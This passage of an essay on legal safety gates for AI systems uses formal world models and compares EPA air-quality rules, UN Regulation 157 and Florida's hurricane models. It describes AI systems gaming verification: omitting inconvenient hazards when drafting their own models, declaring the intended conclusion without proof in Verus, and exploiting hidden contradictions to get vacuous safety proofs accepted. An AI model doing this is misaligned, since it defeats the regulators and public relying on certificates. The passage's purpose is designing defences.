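The last column is the difficult one. If a binding gate allows whatever the model does not cover, developers have an incentive to work in the areas it omits, and a capable AI system could find such gaps faster than a steward closes them. Refusing everything outside the model would stop much harmless work. Refusal is easier to defend for irreversible actions. For other actions, a regulator could fall back on a crude method that deliberately overstates the risk, or allow a short trial under close supervision.

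The applicant has to make the case in both of those fallbacks, which seems right because the applicant knows the system best and gains from its approval. *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a Stanford Law School blog post, reaches a similar conclusion about learned world models, arguing that whoever deploys a system must first establish that the model is valid for the intended use. It also raises the questions of where a model stops being reliable, who approved the evidence, and who can halt deployment when the evidence proves inadequate.

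Reliability is a particular concern for proofs. A model that omits floods will still return a probability of harm for a plant on a flood plain, so users may not notice that the model doesn't cover that case. Each component therefore needs a published statement of the conditions under which people may use it, and the applicant should have to show that the plant meets those conditions.

Drafting errors also do more harm when a model's verdicts are legally binding. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable certificate that would work as a licence to operate. A scoring system rates each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The deployment qualifies only if every score reaches a threshold set by the jurisdiction, and for safety-critical uses the lower end of each confidence interval must reach it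 too. Developers therefore can't set their own threshold, and a good audit trail can't compensate for weak human control. But Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a deployment could fail because its risk is too low. He presumably means the scale to run the other way. A human regulator would see that at once, but software that issues legally binding verdicts would apply the rule as written.

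### The EPA's preferred air-quality models

The United States has given mathematical models presumptive force for decades. A company needs a permit to build or expand a large source of air pollution, and usually has to show by modelling that its emissions will not raise pollutant concentrations above legal limits. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to specify which models to use, which the EPA first did in 1978. The EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024) contains the current rules, in force since January 2025.

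The guideline lists preferred models. An applicant who uses one in the prescribed way does not have to prove that it suits the case. Each model has stated conditions of use. The EPA adopted AERMOD, for instance, for pollution within 50 kilometres of its source. To be listed, a model must pass scientific peer review and a comparison with measurements, and come with full documentation and test data. Its code cannot be proprietary, so a company's opponents can run the same calculation.

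The EPA does not claim that the listed models are always the best. If no candidate clearly performs best, it may choose one for reasons such as past use, public familiarity and cost. According to the guideline, the list exists to promote consistency. That is a good reason to use the listed models by default, but not to require them, because an error in a required model would affect every permit.

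An applicant who wants to use another model has three possible routes:

- The alternative gives the same answers as the preferred model, to within 2%. If the preferred model predicts 50 units of a pollutant, the alternative must predict between 49 and 51.
- The alternative performs better than the preferred model for this application, in a statistical comparison with measured air quality.
- No preferred model exists. The alternative then needs peer review, a theoretical case that it applies to the problem, adequate data, an agreed protocol and tests showing that it is not inappropriately biased. For a permit of this kind, that means no bias towards underestimates.

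The EPA's regional office evaluates the request and must then obtain a memorandum of agreement from the Model Clearinghouse, a central EPA unit that keeps decisions consistent between regions. Without this step, a company with plants in several states could look for the most accommodating office. When states substitute a model in their own clean-air plans, they need written approval, and the substitution is also subject to public notice and comment, according to the copy of the federal rule in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Demonstration of adequacy* (2025).

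A model loses its preferred status if a user changes the code in a way that alters the predicted concentrations, or runs it with options that the guideline does not list. It then becomes an alternative model and needs its own approval. Even a change that should have no effect, such as moving the code to a different type of computer, requires a test case to show that the results stay the same.

The guideline also lets an applicant start with a screening model, which assumes conditions such as the worst plausible weather. If the source meets the limits even then, the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the applicant moves to a more detailed model or accepts controls on the plant. A steward could copy this procedure almost unchanged. In the pump example, a screening component would assume that a shared cause disables the sensor in 10% of pump failures, and any plant that still met the limit would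 not need the argument about wiring.

The five powers are partly separate under this system. The model predicts concentrations, and the legal limits come from other rules. State or local agencies issue many of the permits, while the EPA decides on alternative models. But the EPA also sets the national air-quality standards, so it controls both the official facts and much of the decision about how much risk is acceptable. It uses separate proceedings for new limits and new models, and the public can comment in each. Companies and campaigners can also challenge the guideline in a federal appeals court.

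The greatest difference from AI safety is that pollution monitors produce data all the time. An applicant can therefore show within a reasonable period that a rival model predicts better, which makes the presumption rebuttable in practice as well as in law. Nobody could complete that comparison for a component about rare disasters, because the pump fleet would have to run for centuries. A presumption about such a component would be nearly binding, so a steward would have to accept other grounds for a challenge, such as an engineer's inspection showing that both devices share a cable.

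### A formula for preventable collisions

International rules for cars go further and make a small model a legally binding test. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car on motorways and similar roads for extended periods. The first version took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and permitted speeds up to 60 km/h. The limit is now 130 km/h. A system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", so the regulation has to define a preventable collision.

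For a car that cuts in from the next lane, it does so with a formula. The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a crash if, at the moment the other car's tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the time to collision exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. Two conditions apply. The other car must hold a steady speed that is lower than the automated car's, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

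Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car doing 20 m/s moves in front of it. The relative speed is 10 m/s, so the threshold for time to collision is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 s, which is a gap of 11.8 m. The formula requires the system to avoid the crash at a gap of 13 m, where the time to collision is 1.3 s, but not at 10 m, where it is 1.0 s.

The threshold is equivalent to a simple model of braking. If the automated car waits 0.35 s, the gap shrinks by 3.5 m. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it loses the extra 10 m/s over the next 8.3 m of the gap, and the total is again 11.8 m. The law therefore contains a small world model with two constants, the delay and the braking rate, and changing either one changes which crashes count against the manufacturer. A delay of 0.75 s would make the rule more lenient by raising the threshold to about 1.58 s, while braking at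 7.6 m/s² would make it stricter by lowering the threshold to about 1.01 s.

Both of those substitutes come from elsewhere in the same regulation. An annex describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" human driver, to help decide whether a crash was preventable. One driver reacts only by braking, taking 0.4 s to perceive the risk and waiting another 0.75 s before braking at up to about 7.6 m/s². The other anticipates danger and brakes gently at first, but never harder than 6 m/s². The annex presents both models as guidance, with the expectation that automated systems will prevent some crashes that the human models cannot. The regulation combines a binding formula with advisory models that use different constants, partly because the formula starts timing later, after the other car has been visibly moving for a while.

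The constants determine how strict the law is for manufacturers, even though they look like measurements. Governments and industry argued about such numbers while drafting the rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a Japanese proposal for cut-in thresholds and the car industry's response to proposed deceleration thresholds, both from January 2020. The formula combines three of the five powers because it describes what a car can do, defines the failure and sets the tolerated risk. Outsiders can still see what the negotiators chose when a formula covers one manoeuvre and has two constants, but this would be much harder in a model with thousands of parameters.

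The regulation explicitly addresses cases the formula does not cover, such as when the other car cuts in and brakes at the same time. It recognises that the system may not be able to avoid every such crash, but forbids it to switch itself off or to change its control strategy unreasonably. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, which must demonstrate this to the approval authority. The authority checks the argument with targeted inspections and tests. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

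The formula has been stable so far. The first four supplements to the current version of the regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), deal with matters such as data records, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. Pressure for change has instead concerned approval decisions. When one country's authority approves a type of vehicle, the others recognise its approval, so one authority's lenient reading affects them all. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a draft that would require the approving authority to consult the countries where the system will operate at least 30 days beforehand, and send disputes about interpretation to an existing treaty procedure. A UN working party supported an amended version in September 2026, and the vote is due in March 2027. Countries that shared a formal world model would probably need similar procedures, since a precise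 formula still left the text around it open to interpretation.

### Where a model could attach to AI law

The EU's AI Act could give a model presumptive force through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a published harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider may instead demonstrate compliance in another way, much as a polluter may propose another model to the EPA.

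The Act does not require a formal world model, but it does require providers to test high-risk systems against suitable metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. A standard could therefore name a shared model for calculating the probabilities in one field, such as water pumps, without any change to the Act. Until a standard does so, many providers will choose the thresholds, produce the evidence and assess their own conformity, which gives three of the five powers to the party with the most to gain. Saparning criticises the Act for producing no single object stating that a given system may operate in a given hospital for a given purpose. A certificate tied to a version of a shared model could be such an object, but only if a law required hospitals and regulators to rely on it.

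Regulators of driverless cars have recently moved in a different direction. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that UN negotiators adopted a regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. The system must still meet the standard of a competent human driver, but the manufacturer has to argue that it does.

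This is probably to be expected as the scope widens. Negotiators could agree on a formula for one manoeuvre on one type of road, but a fully automated car must cope with cyclists, roadworks and children. Most AI systems that a world model might govern face at least as wide a range of situations. A formal model could still have a role in such a regime, because UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The proof would then be advisory, as evidence within a larger argument.

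The newer regulation may also weaken the older formula. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed supplement under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to a lane keeping system already approved as part of an automated driving system. This would spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it would also let them replace the fixed test for cut-ins with their own safety cases. Some of those cases may well be more demanding than the formula, but that would depend on the reviewing authority. A legislator who wanted a shared model to be binding would have to check for such alternative routes, or developers could choose the one that gives the model the least authority.

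## Deciding who writes the model

Whatever legal force a model has, somebody must specify how often the sensor is out of service when the pump fails. The author could be the developer seeking approval (here the plant's operator), the regulator, a publicly funded research body or a standards committee. AI systems could also write drafts for people to sign.

The operator knows the most about the plant because it has the wiring diagrams and the alarm's test records. But it loses its permit if the figure is above 1%, so it has an incentive to report a low one, as do banks that write their own risk models. A regulator can compare many plants, and nuclear regulators keep independent models of the reactors they license. But a regulator gets more blame for an accident than for keeping a useful plant from opening, which gives it a reason to prefer high figures, at least until it has issued permits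 that it must defend.

| Author | What it knows best | What it wants | What it costs | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer seeking approval | Its own system and site | Approval | Little public money | The developer, if the law makes it liable |
| Regulator | Patterns across many applicants | To avoid blame, and later to defend its approvals | Permanent expert staff | The agency, before courts and legislators |
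| Publicly funded research body | The science, and any data the law lets it demand | Renewed funding and publishable results | Public money every year | Its funder, which can replace it |
| Standards committee | Whatever its members bring | A compromise its members can accept | Members' time, often unpaid | Hardly anyone, because decisions are collective |
| AI systems with human sign-off | Published work and the files they receive | Hard to establish, and dependent on their training | Cheap drafts, expensive review | Whoever signs |

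Most of this table is based on reasoning about incentives, but there is some evidence from Florida, where private firms, a public university and an expert committee have worked on the same modelling problem for about twenty years.

### Florida's private hurricane models

Florida's home insurers used to estimate hurricane risk mainly from 5 to 25 years of past losses. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew caused $20 billion in insured losses and made 11 insurers insolvent, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). The industry then adopted catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of plausible storms, estimate the damage to insured buildings and produce a probability distribution of losses.

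Higher modelled losses justify higher premiums, so Florida needed someone to judge the models. In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a 12-member panel that sets standards for models and accepts those that meet them. The commission does not write models or approve premiums; the state's Office of Insurance Regulation is responsible for premiums. The Florida statute *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025) requires insurers to base the hurricane part of their rate requests on what the commission has accepted, and forbids them to modify an accepted model.

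By August 2026 the commission had accepted hurricane models from six organisations, according to its list, *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026). Five are private firms: Cotality, Impact Forecasting, Karen Clark & Company, Moody's and Verisk. The sixth is Florida International University (FIU), which runs the state's public model.

An insurer therefore relies on a model that someone else wrote, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one. The statute does not specify which accepted model an insurer must use, so an insurer has a reason to choose the one that predicts the highest losses for the houses it insures. Modelling firms have a reason to please insurers, because insurers are among their customers. A pump operator could choose a model in the same way, but would favour low figures.

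The commission holds individual experts responsible for each model. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) requires a modelling organisation to have a Florida-licensed engineer, a meteorologist, a statistician, an actuary and a computer scientist review its submission. The experts certify that the model meets the standards in their field, that the supporting information is accurate, unbiased and complete, and that nobody has influenced their opinion. They must sign again after any modification. The organisation must also disclose who owns it, what else it sells, whether anyone has challenged its models in court and whether it has a continuing relationship with its outside reviewers.

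The commissioners, by contrast, are unpaid and have no legal liability for what they do in the role. Few professors would volunteer if they could be sued over hurricane losses. A steward could offer its reviewers the same protection, but the law would then have to make someone else liable for a bad model, most naturally the applicant or the organisation that wrote it.

Florida's committee also shows how a panel can lose expertise. In November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. One official, the state's chief financial officer, is responsible for all five appointments. A separate team of 11 outside experts, three of them meteorologists, inspects the models, but they may only verify information and report what they observe, not judge whether a model is appropriate. A steward could avoid this problem by dividing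 appointments among several bodies and by refusing to accept a component while nobody on the panel knows its subject.

Committees can write figures themselves, as UN negotiators did for the lane-keeping formula. Florida's arrangement, in which a committee sets the tests and other people write the models, looks more practical for a large model.

### The public model beside them

In Florida, private firms can keep the design of their models secret. The regulator, the commission and the state's consumer advocate may see trade secrets, but the commission discusses them in closed meetings and the public has no access to the recordings. In 2006 Kevin McCarty, then the insurance commissioner, complained that hidden assumptions made it hard to evaluate insurers' requests for higher rates (Insurance Journal, 2006). The state responded to this secrecy by paying for its own model.

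Florida's Office of Insurance Regulation hired Florida International University in 2001 to build the state's public hurricane loss model. The work took four years and cost $2.7 million. The model went into service in March 2006, and the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepted it in August 2007 under the process the commission uses for private models.

A separate law, the Florida Statutes' *Public hurricane loss projection model; reporting of data by insurers* (2025), requires insurers to give the public model's authors data on their losses and the properties they insure within 30 days of a written request. Private firms can't demand this data. Insurers may in turn use the model for a fee that covers its running costs, and see all its assumptions. For AI safety, a duty to supply data could matter as much as the money, because a research body could not say much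 about shared causes of pump failure if operators withheld their incident records.

The regulator uses the model to check rate requests and to test whether insurers could survive a major storm. Citizens, the state's own property insurer, and the state fund that reimburses insurers after hurricanes also use it, alongside private models.

In an early test, the public model put insured losses from Hurricane Wilma, which struck in 2005, at $7 billion, close to the actual $6.9 billion. The private models' estimates ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, according to Insurance Journal. One storm is weak evidence of accuracy, because premiums depend on average losses over many possible storms, and a model could match Wilma while getting that average wrong. The range of the private estimates is more informative, because the highest was six times the lowest and a state that relied on a single author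 would have seen only one of them.

Public authorship seems to have changed the regulator's bargaining position more than it changed the market. The regulator gained a second calculation whose assumptions it could inspect and discuss openly. *Loss modeling to drive insurance premiums determination*, a page from the UN's disaster risk agency, UNDRR, credits the model with lowering rates in some cases and raising them in others where insurers would otherwise have risked insolvency. If that is right, the model is not simply a tool for holding premiums down. But private firms still supply most of the accepted hurricane models, their trade secrets remain protected, and insurers can still choose their models. FIU's *Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* describes the public model as a "type of balance or check on the proprietary models", which is about right.

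The effect on competition was clearer in flood insurance. Until November 2024, only one firm, Karen Clark & Company, had an accepted flood model (Insurance Journal, 2024). The commission then accepted a public model from FIU and a private one from Impact Forecasting.

Shahid Hamid, the finance professor who led the hurricane project, called it independent of both the insurance industry and state regulators. This overstates its independence from the regulator, which owns the model, pays FIU to manage it and uses the results. One of the regulator's actuaries also sits on the commission that accepts the model. Hamid himself had served on the commission for two years before he bid for the work, according to FIU's *Windstorm model makes an impact*. This gave him a good idea of what the commission wanted, but a rival bidder might reasonably have objected. The commission's current rules, in *Commission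 Structure* (2025), forbid modelling organisations from contacting commissioners or the expert team directly, except when taking part remotely in a virtual review.

Funding is the other weakness. The legislature provided $1.273 million to improve the model in the 2023–24 financial year and $2.273 million in the next. A single year's budget for improvements was close to the original cost of building the model, without adjusting for inflation. In 2025 a bill proposed moving the model to a new centre at Florida State University, although the commission still listed FIU as the model's home in August 2026. The proposed centre would have replaced an earlier one that stopped operating after the legislature ended its funding. A public author can lose its budget or its host for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, so a steward's contract should require the code, data and documentation to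 pass to a successor.

### AI systems as drafters

ARIA's programme instead proposes that AI systems do much of the writing. An expert starts with an informal description, such as "the alarm should still work if the pump loses power". An AI assistant turns it into a formal draft, which the expert can read as text or as a diagram. Software checks that the parts of the draft fit together. Other tools then look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and the expert edits the model in response. The system records each change, including abandoned attempts, so that a reviewer can find out where an assumption came from.

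Under the programme's 2024 thesis, people would audit every change that an AI system proposed. Ammann now wants a small team to direct and audit a much larger group of AI agents, using software that flags the decisions that most need attention. She still expects people to examine specifications and assumptions carefully. That priority is sensible when agents are producing proofs, because a checker can verify the proofs. It helps less with a world model, because a world model consists largely of assumptions.

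Drafting may become very quick while review stays slow. If an AI system writes a component with 2,000 parameters in an afternoon, and an expert needs half an hour to check the evidence for each one, the review takes 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. Reviewers could begin with the parameters that can change the verdict, and the sensor figure would be near the top of that list. But the list includes only parameters that are in the draft, so it would not show reviewers that the draft had left out a shared power supply.

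Ammann lists how far people can rely on AI agents as an open question for the programme. In ARIA's February 2025 call for proposals, Dalrymple planned to judge the review tools by asking the programme's other research teams how relevant, useful and fast the interfaces were. This method was not designed to answer Ammann's question, and people may like a tool that makes a faulty model look convincing. A more informative test would be to plant known errors in AI-written models and count how many the reviewers find.

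Florida's commission has already written rules for AI-assisted authorship. Its 2025 standards require modelling organisations to document where they use AI, including the data, training procedures and measures of effectiveness. For software, organisations must also list acceptable and prohibited uses, describe how they check for faulty output and name the people responsible. They decide for themselves which uses to prohibit, and the human experts must still sign. The rules are untested, because the hurricane models on the August 2026 list all passed under the 2023 standards. They would still be a good minimum for a steward, since a signature means little if the expert doesn't know which parts a machine wrote.

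### Whether a system may draft its own model

It is harder to decide whether the AI system awaiting approval should be allowed to draft the model. There are reasonable arguments for allowing it. A system that will run the plant may have read every maintenance log and could notice a connection that the engineers missed. It might also be the operator's most capable system. And if people review every assumption, it may seem not to matter who wrote the first draft.

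Who writes the model matters because reviewers are much better at checking a figure in front of them than at noticing that a whole cause of failure is missing. A system trained to obtain certificates may have learned to leave out inconvenient causes. Even without that tendency, a system that overlooks shared circuits when it designs a plant will probably overlook them when it describes the plant.

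Suppose the AI system creates a dangerous shared circuit in 5% of plants, and the drafter of the world model misses such circuits 5% of the time. If the two errors are independent, both happen in 0.25% of plants, or one in 400. But if the same blind spot causes both, they can happen together in as many as 5% of plants, or one in 20. The AI system and the drafter can then fail together, like the pump and sensor in the earlier example.

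A close relative of the system poses much the same risk. Relatives should include any system built from the same base model, trained on the other's output or trained by the same developer with similar methods. Even systems from different developers may make the same mistakes, because they may have learned from much of the same text. A steward could test for this by giving both systems descriptions of old plants with known hidden connections. If each system misses 5% of the connections and about 0.25% are missed by both, their errors look independent. If nearly 5% are missed by both, one system is a poor check on the other.

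A complete ban would waste the system's information, some of which can be used safely. When a specification must hold for every distribution in a credal set, adding a distribution cannot improve the worst case. A system therefore can't make its own approval easier by widening the model, for example by suggesting that one flood could reach both devices. It should be free to propose such additions, with enough screening to exclude frivolous proposals and attempts to block a competitor. It should not draft changes that narrow the model by removing a possibility or lowering a figure. Its developer can still submit the system's analysis as evidence for such a change, which reviewers should treat like any other claim from an applicant.

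### An authorship rule for the pump and its sensor

The steward cautiously assumes at first that the sensor is down in 10% of pump failures. It hires a public research group to divide that figure by cause, using incident records that operators must supply. Suppose the group attributes 6 percentage points to shared power supplies, 3.2 to floods, 0.1 to independent sensor failures and 0.7 to unidentified shared causes. An operator may ask for a lower figure by showing that a cause does not apply to its plant, but the research group writes any change to the model.

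| Evidence accepted | Sensor down, as a share of pump failures | Risk of harm per year | Result at a limit of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | Fails |
| Separate power supplies | 4% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Fails |
| Separate power supplies and no shared flood risk | 0.8% | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Passes |

To remove the first cause, an electrical engineer appointed by the steward must trace the pump's and alarm's power supplies back to their sources, including any backup, and then cut the pump's supply to confirm that the alarm still works. To remove the second, the operator must provide a survey showing where the pump and alarm are, and a flood study showing that no plausible flood reaches both. An accident-free record is not enough, because pumps fail too rarely for such a record to prove much.

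No inspection can remove the 0.7 points for unidentified causes, because inspectors can only rule out causes they have thought of. The research group may revise that figure for the whole industry when new incident data arrive, but not for one applicant. Anyone may propose an additional cause, including the AI system that will run the plant. The file must list every AI system that helped with the analysis and state whether each is related to the one that will run the plant.

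Four people sign the result:

- An officer of the operating company certifies that the plant matches the drawings and that the company has disclosed all relevant incidents.
- The electrical engineer certifies the inspection of the power supplies.
- A flood specialist with no stake in the plant certifies the flood study.
- A named member of the research group certifies the division by cause and the final figure.

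The steward checks that the signatures and evidence are complete before entering 0.8% for this plant. The regulator signs only the permit, so that it cannot lower the sensor figure for a plant it wants to approve. Any change to the wiring or the position of either device cancels the relevant signatures, and the figure for that cause returns to its default until someone reinspects the plant.

If the operator concealed a cable, it is liable for the consequences. An engineer or flood specialist who certified work they had not done answers to their profession and, if the law provides for it, to a court. If the research group's figure of 0.7 points proves too low, no single plant is at fault, and the steward has to correct it for all of them.

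## Reviewing the model before it is relied on

The four signatures on the pump's file cover one figure for one plant. Before operators rely on the shared model, somebody also has to check the rest of it, including how that figure combines with components that other people wrote. The review has five parts, and software can help with each, but people still have to make the important judgements.

| Check | What software can do | What people have to do |
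|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Search for contradictions among the assumptions | Decide which assumption to correct |
| Fit to data | Compare predictions with measurements | Judge whether the data cover the dangerous cases |
| Coverage of hazards | Compare the model with lists of known hazards | Look for causes that are on no list |
| Limits of validity | Reject a plant outside the stated limits | Set the limits |
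| Agreement with intent | Translate the formal text back into English and run test cases | Decide whether the result is what they meant |

Consistency comes first because a contradictory model implies every prediction, including those that match the data.

### How a contradiction lets every plant pass

Suppose two research groups write components that both mention s, the share of pump failures in which the sensor is down. One component contains the statement s = 0.001 and the other s = 0.1. Each is plausible alone, and the two statements may be thousands of lines apart. A program searching for a proof of safety can then reason as follows:

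1. Both statements hold, so 0.001 = 0.1.
2. Subtracting 0.001 from both sides gives 0 = 0.099, and dividing by 0.099 gives 0 = 1.
3. Let r be the yearly risk of harm at any plant. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so r = r × 1.
4. Since 1 = 0, r = r × 0 = 0.
5. Zero is below the limit of 10⁻⁶, so the plant passes.

Every step follows the rules of arithmetic, so the verifier accepts the proof. It uses no facts about the plant and would work equally well for a plant with no alarm. The same assumptions also prove that r = 1, but an applicant only has to prove safety and has no reason to submit this second proof.

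Contradictions that involve no numbers have the same effect. If a model implies both P and not-P, it also implies any claim Q. "P or Q" follows from P, and not-P rules out P, leaving Q. Logicians call a proof of this kind vacuous.

This model asserts two conflicting figures about the same world. A credal set avoids the problem by keeping them as alternatives. Reviewers should therefore check that drafters have entered any scientific disagreement as alternatives and not as two facts.

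### Detecting empty proofs

The simplest test is to have a theorem prover try to derive an obvious falsehood, such as 0 = 1, from the model's assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the model contains a contradiction, and the proof shows which assumptions are involved. If it fails, the model may be consistent or the prover may have run out of time.

A reviewer can also submit a plant that the verifier should reject, such as one without an alarm. Every pump failure in this plant harms someone, so the yearly risk is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the limit. If the verifier certifies the plant, something is wrong with the model. This test can also expose errors that don't produce a contradiction, such as a misplaced decimal point.

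In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe a test for individual proofs. They used AI agents to translate part of a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, and an AI judge approved a theorem whose hypotheses could not all be true. They then added the test, which replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

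For a small component, a reviewer can prove that the assumptions are consistent by finding one concrete case that satisfies all of them. A table of simulated pump failures might be enough.

These tests need to run on the assembled model and again for each certificate, because shared components that are consistent by themselves may contradict the facts of a particular plant. Suppose one component assumes that the site never floods, and the operator's file correctly records a flood last spring. Combining the two would create a contradiction that lets the plant pass whether or not it is safe.

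A proof also establishes nothing if its author assumed the conclusion. Verification languages let programmers declare facts without proof, for instance about hardware. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes how an AI agent could misuse this feature by declaring what it was supposed to prove, in which case the verifier would still report no errors. Reviewers can guard against this by scanning proofs for such declarations and checking that the agent has not altered the problem. A steward could publish a list of permitted declarations and reject any proof that adds another.

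The proof checker can also have faults. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. A researcher had found the bug with the help of an AI model. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept a proof of a falsehood. The bug did not affect the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, which is a good reason to require that tool for every certificate.

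### Contradictions in SUMO and Cyc

Large formal descriptions of the world already exist, although no permit depends on them. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) contains about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written logical statements on subjects from weather to geography. Pease and Schulz report in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that its maintainers typically find a few contradictions each year, as theorem provers become able to follow longer chains of reasoning.

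One of these contradictions involved the United Nations. SUMO contained a rule that anything located in an air stream is a gas. It also implied that every region, including an air stream, has something physical in it. Nothing prevented that thing from being the United Nations, which counted as physical but could not be a gas. The proof took 120 steps. The rule should have said "part of" instead of "located in", because a bird can be located in an air stream without being a gas.

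A person would be unlikely to find this contradiction by reading, and a prover could not find it by searching all of SUMO at once. The maintainers generated 45,387 overlapping subsets of the statements and ran a prover on each, which took over a day. They then removed statements from the proof one at a time to see which it needed. The contradiction remained without the United Nations, because any similar organisation would also produce it, but it disappeared once they corrected the rule about air streams.

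A search that finds no contradiction in a large model is weak evidence that the model has none. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues tested 48,600 subsets of an older version of SUMO. They found contradictions in 653, all of which contained the same faulty definition of the union of two sets. The prover showed that another 6,566 were consistent, but ran out of time on the remaining 41,381, or 85%.

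Pease and Schulz note that people used SUMO productively while some contradictions remained hidden. A proof is still sound if the statements it uses are consistent with each other, even if there are errors elsewhere. Ordinary users are unlikely to stumble on a contradiction that takes 120 steps to derive, but an AI system searching for a certificate to pass a safety gate might find it and use it.

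Cyc, an older project to write down common-sense knowledge, handles conflicting theories by dividing its statements into contexts called microtheories. Statements should be consistent within a microtheory but may contradict those in another. Cyc answers a question using a chosen microtheory and the more general ones it draws on, so contradictions elsewhere don't affect the answer. In the pump example, one microtheory could treat the sensor as independent and another could include the shared power supply.

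Such separation is probably unavoidable in a large model. Chaudhri, Katragadda and colleagues (2014) observe in *Inconsistency Monitoring in a Large Scientific Knowledge Base* that scientists' ways of modelling a subject change over time, so contradictory approaches can coexist in one knowledge base. For a safety gate, as with rival models on Gaia, the applicant should not choose the context, and the plant should have to pass in every context the steward has admitted.

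Separation does not prevent ordinary mistakes either. Schulz and colleagues found two contradictions in part of OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc, including one from statements that confused periods of time with geographical regions. They found none in the unaltered Mizar library of formal mathematics, whose 146,700 statements include many theorems with proofs. Statements about the world have no such proofs, so a world model is likely to resemble SUMO more than Mizar.

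### Fit to data

A model can fit plenty of data while its most important figures remain untested. A sensor that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, so a fleet of 1,000 sensors would accumulate almost 8,800 hours of downtime annually, enough to check that figure well. But the research group attributed only 0.1 of its 10 percentage points to independent sensor failures. It attributed the other 9.9 points to shared causes, which appear in the data only when a pump fails too. That 9.9-point figure could remain an educated guess even if the component matched thousands of hours of records.

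Reviewers should report the fit separately for each parameter, starting with those that could change the verdict. Where accident data are scarce, they can test the causes instead, as the inspections behind the pump's four signatures do.

Learned models need a further test because nobody chose their parameters individually. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether such a model assigns enough probability to explanations that scientists have already published. If engineers have documented shared power failures and the learned model gives them a probability near zero, a reviewer has found a problem without any new measurements.

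The monitoring Dalrymple planned would continue this comparison once the system is running. An alert that the sensor and pump lost power together would be valuable even if nobody was hurt.

### Where verified software still fails

The hardest part of the review is finding hazards that the model leaves out. Software engineers have some experience with this problem, because a proof about a program also depends on assumptions about everything around the program.

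Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that coordinate data across several computers. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified program to the network and the operating system, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. One server, for example, crashed when a request arrived in pieces, because its code treated the result of each network call as a complete request.

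The proofs had prevented the protocol bugs that unverified systems of this kind often have. The remaining bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code where verified components met unverified ones. The researchers built a testing tool for these connections that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

More recent evidence supports this. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes feeding a verified compression program huge numbers of unusual inputs. An extract in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code but revealed two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. Lean's developers fixed it in April, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean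 4.29.1* (2026).

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large effort to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. The effort did uncover missing safety annotations and documentation that misdescribed what functions do. Writing formal specifications also forced people to clarify vague requirements.

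Specifications can be wrong too. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped develop. His team twice found bugs in the specifications, but users more often found them in unverified connecting code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two other libraries from Bhargavan's firm, Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi's firm is in a public dispute with Cryspen, so his account needs independent confirmation, but both men report that most of the bugs were outside the verified code.

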